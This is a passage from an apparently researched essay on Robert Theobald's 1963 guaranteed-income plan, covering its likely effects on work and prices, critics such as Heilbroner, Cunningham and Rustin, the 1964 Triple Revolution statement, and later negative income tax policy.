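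Most people therefore kept working, but the trial did not include the riskiest feature of Theobald's plan: a low-paid worker who quit would lose only a tenth of their wage. Trial recipients kept the full $1,000 however much they earned, so anyone who quit lost their whole wage. They also had a reason to hold on to their jobs because the payments ended after three years, whereas Theobald promised an income for life. The amounts were not very different, since the trial's $12,000 a year was worth roughly $1,300 in 1963 prices. More people would probably have stopped working under Theobald's plan.

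Other recent trials have had more encouraging results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute working paper, reports that the share of people employed rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across thirty randomized American pilots. Only four of these pilots paid 500 or more people, so many of the individual results are imprecise. The federal government ran four negative income tax experiments between 1968 and 1980. These were closer to Theobald's plan because the payments shrank as people earned more, but Vivalt and colleagues warn that participants misreported their income and dropped out unevenly.

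### Whether prices would rise

Rousseas expected the payments to cause inflation. He saw nothing in Theobald's scheme that would keep total spending in line with the supply of goods and services. He argued that once the country reached full employment, productivity might grow too slowly to meet the extra demand, partly because Americans were buying more services, which were harder to automate than "Yo-Yos and bottle caps." Rising prices would make the poor "poor all over again." The government would then have to raise both the basic and middle-class payments, which would push prices up further.

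How soon this happened would depend on how much capacity was idle, and Rousseas accepted that some was. In 1963 a program costing $16 billion would have used only about a quarter of Theobald's $60 billion, and companies could have met much of the new demand by hiring people and reopening idle plants. By early 1966, when unemployment was much lower, they could do less of this.

Cash payments in much poorer places have had little effect on prices. Knight (2026), in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*, reports research by the economist Dennis Egger, who found that each dollar given out by the charity GiveDirectly generated about $2.50 in local economic activity over thirty months, with only marginal price increases. But a village can bring in goods from neighboring towns when demand rises, which is harder for a whole country already at full employment.

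At full employment, the best reply to Rousseas is that the government can pay for the program with taxes. If it collects $16 billion and pays out the same amount, total spending rises only because the recipients spend more of each dollar than the taxpayers would have. If the recipients spend all of it and the taxpayers would have spent 90 percent, spending rises by $1.6 billion, or about a quarter of one percent of national output in 1963. Increases in the floor need not start an inflationary spiral either, because tax revenue also rises with prices.

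However, taxes cannot replace goods and services that nobody produces. If Hazlitt's worker quits, $2,500 of work disappears while his family has only $250 less to spend. If enough people did the same, the government would have to raise taxes again to prevent inflation, and the country would be poorer even if prices stayed stable. A lower withdrawal rate would have reduced this risk but cost taxpayers more. Theobald was counting on machines to do the work instead.

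## How the book was received

The economist Robert Heilbroner, author of *The Worldly Philosophers*, mocked Theobald's proposal for a guaranteed income in a 1963 review. He wrote that Theobald "now produces with a flourish his Magic Rejuvenation Pill" and called the proposal "an intellectual bagatelle" and "a cute idea". These quotations come from a hostile letter that Theobald (1966) sent to The New York Review of Books. Theobald chose the phrases and left out the surrounding sentences, so they are better evidence of Heilbroner's tone than of his reasons. Heilbroner apparently objected in part because he thought the plan was politically impossible, since Theobald claimed in the letter that events had proved Heilbroner wrong about this.

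Heilbroner soon became more sympathetic. In March 1966 he wrote that total demand might one day reach a ceiling, which would limit employment, and that in the long run he "would have no objection to the guaranteed income". But he thought the long run was "still a long way off". Theobald accused him of straddling two views and told him to make up his mind.

Heilbroner could consistently expect a guaranteed income to become necessary and still think it was too early to introduce one. Theobald replied that people would not wait and would restructure their own lives, but his reply does not show that jobs were disappearing. With unemployment at about 4 percent, Heilbroner had the better case on timing. His patience is harder to reconcile with The Triple Revolution, a statement he had signed in 1964. Its signers wrote that joblessness and inadequate incomes "confront us now" and were not a problem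 for some society three or four generations away.

### The Triple Revolution

The statement brought Theobald's ideas to a much larger audience. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent it to President Johnson in March 1964 with a covering letter signed by twenty-six people, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the student leader Tom Hayden. Heilbroner did not sign the letter, but he appears in the longer list of names at the end of the printed statement, along with Dwight Macdonald and the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin. W. H. Ferry, an officer of the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, handled the correspondence with the White House.

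The three revolutions were cybernation, nuclear weapons that could destroy civilization but not win a war, and the worldwide demand for human rights. The signers concentrated on cybernation. They argued that paying people only through jobs had become "the main brake" on what the economy could produce, because people without wages could not buy its output. They asked for an "unqualified commitment" to give every individual and family an adequate income as a matter of right.

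This is the central argument of *Free Men and Free Markets*, but the signers named no amount and left out the premium and the higher payment for the middle class. It is not clear how much of the statement Theobald wrote. Parts of his August 1964 essay match it closely, including the passage on older workers who call themselves retired, so he either helped draft it or later borrowed from it.

Theobald did not agree with all of it. Most of the signers wanted a large program of public spending for the transition to the new economy. They proposed training an extra 100,000 teachers a year, building 700,000 to 1,000,000 low-cost homes a year, and spending at least $2 billion a year on public works. In a footnote, Theobald and James Boggs, a Detroit auto worker and writer, objected that machines rather than people would fill new openings for conventional work, and that these proposals suited the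 old economy of scarcity.

The program was also small compared with the problem the signers described. They counted more than eight million people who wanted jobs and did not have them. They estimated that each $1 billion of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs, so $2 billion would employ at most 400,000 people. The teaching and housing programs would have employed more, but a reader who accepted the signers' diagnosis had good reason to side with Theobald and Boggs.

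Another part of the statement fits badly with Theobald's book. The signers wanted public planning bodies to take on the "conscious and rational direction of economic life", and suggested that the government use its licensing power to control the speed of cybernation. Theobald had warned in 1963 that government control of the market would restrict freedom. Yet in the footnote he objected only to the transition program, and he recorded no reservation about the pages on planning. Gunnar Myrdal was more careful, and added a note that he agreed broadly, "though not entirely".

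Lee C. White, an assistant special counsel to the president, replied for the White House on April 6. He listed what Johnson was already doing, including the war on poverty, a committee on the economic effects of disarmament, and a request to Congress for a commission on technological change. He promised "thoughtful consideration" but did not mention a guaranteed income or address the argument in the committee's covering letter that the war on poverty and the new commissions would fall short. But the commission on technological change went on to recommend an income floor in 1966.

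### The press and a conservative reply

The philosopher Robert L. Cunningham wrote in the conservative journal Modern Age that more than five hundred newspapers and magazines had covered The Triple Revolution within about a year. The income guarantee drew the most scorn. The New York Herald Tribune headed its editorial "Just Roll Around Heaven All Day", and the Chicago Tribune chose "The More Abundant Hell". Ferry complained that many readers thought the committee wanted a society of people who cashed government checks, drank beer and watched television.

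Cunningham did not find the proposal laughable, but he thought it addressed a problem that did not exist. His best point was that using a machine to do a job may cost more than doing it another way. He gave the example of Morris Motors in England, which installed automatic transfer machinery in 1927 when simpler methods using more workers would have been cheaper. He also quoted the economist Yale Brozen's estimate that automating American manufacturing as fully as the technology of the time allowed would cost $2.5 trillion. That was about four years of the country's entire output. Manufacturers were spending only about $15 billion a year on new plants and equipment, so full automation would have taken well over a century even if they had spent all of that money on it.

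This is a strong reply to anyone who expected most factory jobs to vanish within a few years, but a weaker one to longer forecasts, because it assumes that automation stays expensive. Brozen thought the cost would have to fall to less than a sixth of what it was then for full automation to be possible, and he did not expect this in the foreseeable future. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution claimed that a durable machine could already cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced. At that price, a machine pays for itself in about four months. Both figures could be right, since the committee was describing the cheapest cases and Brozen was averaging over all of manufacturing, including the tasks hardest to automate.

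Cunningham then imagined fifty million robots that cost nothing marching into factories and offices. He argued that people would still want things the robots did not supply, so displaced workers would face "a monstrous task of job reallocation" but not permanent unemployment. As with the horses, this conclusion depends on whether people can do the remaining jobs and earn a living from them. Cunningham had better evidence for the 1960s from West Germany. Output per worker had risen faster there than in the United States, yet the country had six vacancies for every unemployed person and was bringing in unskilled workers from Turkey who could not speak German.

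Very little of this was about Theobald's book. Cunningham quoted its description of the American economy as "a whirling dervish economy dependent on compulsive consumption", and replied that Americans had taken about 40 percent of their productivity gains as shorter hours. Compulsive consumers would presumably have worked longer and bought more.

Cunningham was surprisingly friendly to a guaranteed income in his conclusion. He thought it would be a better way to help poor people who could not work than the existing mixture of programs, although he preferred to call it charity rather than a right. He cited Friedman's calculation that the $45 billion spent on welfare programs in 1963 was enough to give each household in the poorest tenth of the population $7,800, more than the median family earned. But most of the money was already going to other people, including retired workers on Social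 Security, and they would have lost it. Cunningham also proposed monthly payments to Black Americans, perhaps for ten years, as compensation for slavery.

### The dispute over the plan's politics

In 1965 the editors of *Partisan Review* invited Nat Hentoff and Michael Harrington to debate whether there was a new radicalism in America. Hentoff (1965) included Theobald's plan among the new radicals' proposals. He liked the idea that people could receive enough to live on by right, without welfare investigators, and he mocked Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz for saying that the world did not owe anybody a living.

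Hentoff also warned that, given American values at the time, the plan might lead to something like the bland future described by Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology who feared that technical efficiency was taking over human life. He therefore wanted to change education and the meaning of work as well. Young people could leave school and return easily, and those who chose to live on a minimum income would have learned how to use their time. He quoted Hayden's suggestion of thousands of new vocations, such as aides who would look after children's learning outside the classroom.

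Stephen Rousseas, in his *New Radicalism* reply, accused Hentoff of adopting the plan "uncritically" and missing its "middle-class conservative bias". He thought the title *Free Men and Free Markets* was enough to reveal this bias. He also found it odd that Hentoff had rejected government spending and job training as not radical enough, and then welcomed an economic conservative. The charge that Hentoff was uncritical is unfair, since Hentoff had warned that the plan could go wrong. A person can support free markets and still want to end the rule that people must work for a living.

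Rustin was a more interesting critic because he had signed The Triple Revolution himself. He had organized the 1963 March on Washington for jobs and freedom before signing the statement, which described promises of jobs as "a cruel and dangerous hoax". By the time he joined the *Partisan Review* debate, he was worried about who would control the alternative. Rustin (1965) noted Hentoff's warning about the plan and asked who would bring about the change in values that Hentoff thought it needed.

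In the *New Radicalism* debate, Rustin argued that without a mass movement, radical ideas either fade or end up serving the people already in power. He thought Theobald's proposal was fairly similar to Friedman's and could become "a device whereby the haves buy off the have-nots". The people receiving the money would have no part in production, so they could not strike and would have little to bargain with.

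Theobald's constitutional right to an income was partly an answer to this danger, but adding it to the Constitution would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Rustin pointed out that no community project run by Students for a Democratic Society, the main organization of the student left, had a steady membership of more than fifty local people. The NAACP, a civil rights organization that many new radicals dismissed, had more than half a million members. Without a coalition of groups that size, poor people would have had to take whatever income guarantee the majority was willing to give. Rustin wrote only that the plan could turn out this way, and his argument is more about political strategy than the merits of an income floor.

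### Attention in Washington

Officials became interested in income guarantees soon afterwards. Peel recorded that Sargent Shriver, who ran the federal antipoverty agency, recommended a negative income tax in late 1965. The president's 1966 economic report described payments based on how far a family's income fell below subsistence, and called them the most direct way to reduce poverty. In his 1967 report, Johnson promised a commission to study the proposals. Theobald therefore had some grounds for telling Heilbroner that politics had moved in his direction, but officials were mostly considering the negative income tax, and they saw it as a way to address poverty rather than automation.

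In December 1966, Theobald, Friedman and Tobin each presented a plan for a guaranteed income at a symposium held by the United States Chamber of Commerce. Henry Hazlitt and Representative Thomas Curtis spoke against the idea. Theobald testified before the Joint Economic Committee of Congress in June 1968.

In her Library of Congress report, Peel treated Theobald's plan as a serious option and set it beside negative income tax proposals from Friedman, Tobin, Schwartz, Robert Lampman and the Ripon Society. One argument she listed against guaranteed incomes was that there was no compelling evidence that computers were rapidly making human work obsolete. She added that this objection applied to Theobald's plan but had little relevance to the others.

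Schwartz proposed much the same guaranteed income, but he based his case on poverty rather than on Theobald's forecast of unemployment, so falling unemployment did not undermine it. Like Theobald, he thought the income should be an absolute right, and he was willing to include a work incentive mainly to win public support.

Congress was trying to strengthen the connection between income and work that Theobald wanted to weaken. Its 1967 welfare amendments required states, by July 1969, to ignore the first $30 of a family's monthly earnings and a third of the rest when calculating its payment. Families would then lose about 67 cents in benefits for each dollar they earned above $30, instead of the full dollar. The amendments also set up a program to place welfare recipients in jobs or training.

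### How much influence the book had

Theobald probably did more to publicize the guaranteed income than to shape the plans that politicians considered. Nixon's Family Assistance Plan of 1969 would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with children, less than half of Theobald's $3,400. It reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $720 a year, and it required many of the adults to register for work or training. The federal experiment that began in New Jersey in 1968 tested withdrawal rates of 30, 50 and 70 percent. Both used the methods of Friedman, Tobin and the other negative income tax economists, and all of their withdrawal rates were lower than the 90 percent in Theobald's illustration.

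The historian Felicia Kornbluh counts Theobald among the writers who brought the basic income into public debate, though she does not directly compare his influence with Friedman's or Tobin's. She describes him as an amateur economist who took Friedman's idea and expanded it into a book. "Amateur" is a little harsh for a consulting economist. The debt to Friedman is also doubtful, since Theobald's argument is much closer to Galbraith's in *The Affluent Society*. Cunningham, Rustin and even Ferry all noticed a resemblance to Friedman, but in the cash payment rather than the reasoning behind it.

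Kornbluh thinks the civil rights movement influenced the demand for a guaranteed income as much as any of these writers did. She considers the welfare rights movement, an organization of poor people and their allies, the most important political force behind the demand by the late 1960s. That makes it unlikely that any one book was decisive. She also suggests that income grants may have appealed to politicians as an easier way to keep the peace than desegregating trade unions and private companies. Rustin had feared something similar in 1965.

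Her main criticism of the book is that Theobald wrote as if the economy had once provided a job for everyone who needed one. Labor markets had also left people out before computers. She adds that his theory did not account for mothers. A woman at home with small children had no job to lose to a machine, yet she needed an income as much as a displaced factory worker did. Basic economic security would have paid her too, so Theobald's proposal covered people whose lack of income his theory did not explain.

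In February 1970 Donald Rumsfeld, who then ran the antipoverty agency, told reporters that early results from New Jersey showed no decline in work. Kornbluh thinks this was the wrong defense, because the early advocates of a basic income wanted to free people's incomes from the labor market, and she urges later supporters to state that aim openly. By that standard, the small drop in working hours that Vivalt and colleagues found would not count as a failure, though someone would still have to produce the goods and services that recipients bought.

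The Nation returned to the essay in 2013, called it "magisterial", and claimed that all the urgent problems Theobald described had grown worse. Income inequality had certainly increased. Unemployment was also higher than in 1963, at above 7 percent, but the country was still recovering from the financial crisis, and by 2019 the rate was below 4 percent. Poverty had not grown worse by the official measure. It was about 15 percent in 2012, compared with the Council of Economic Advisers' figure of 18 percent for 1964.
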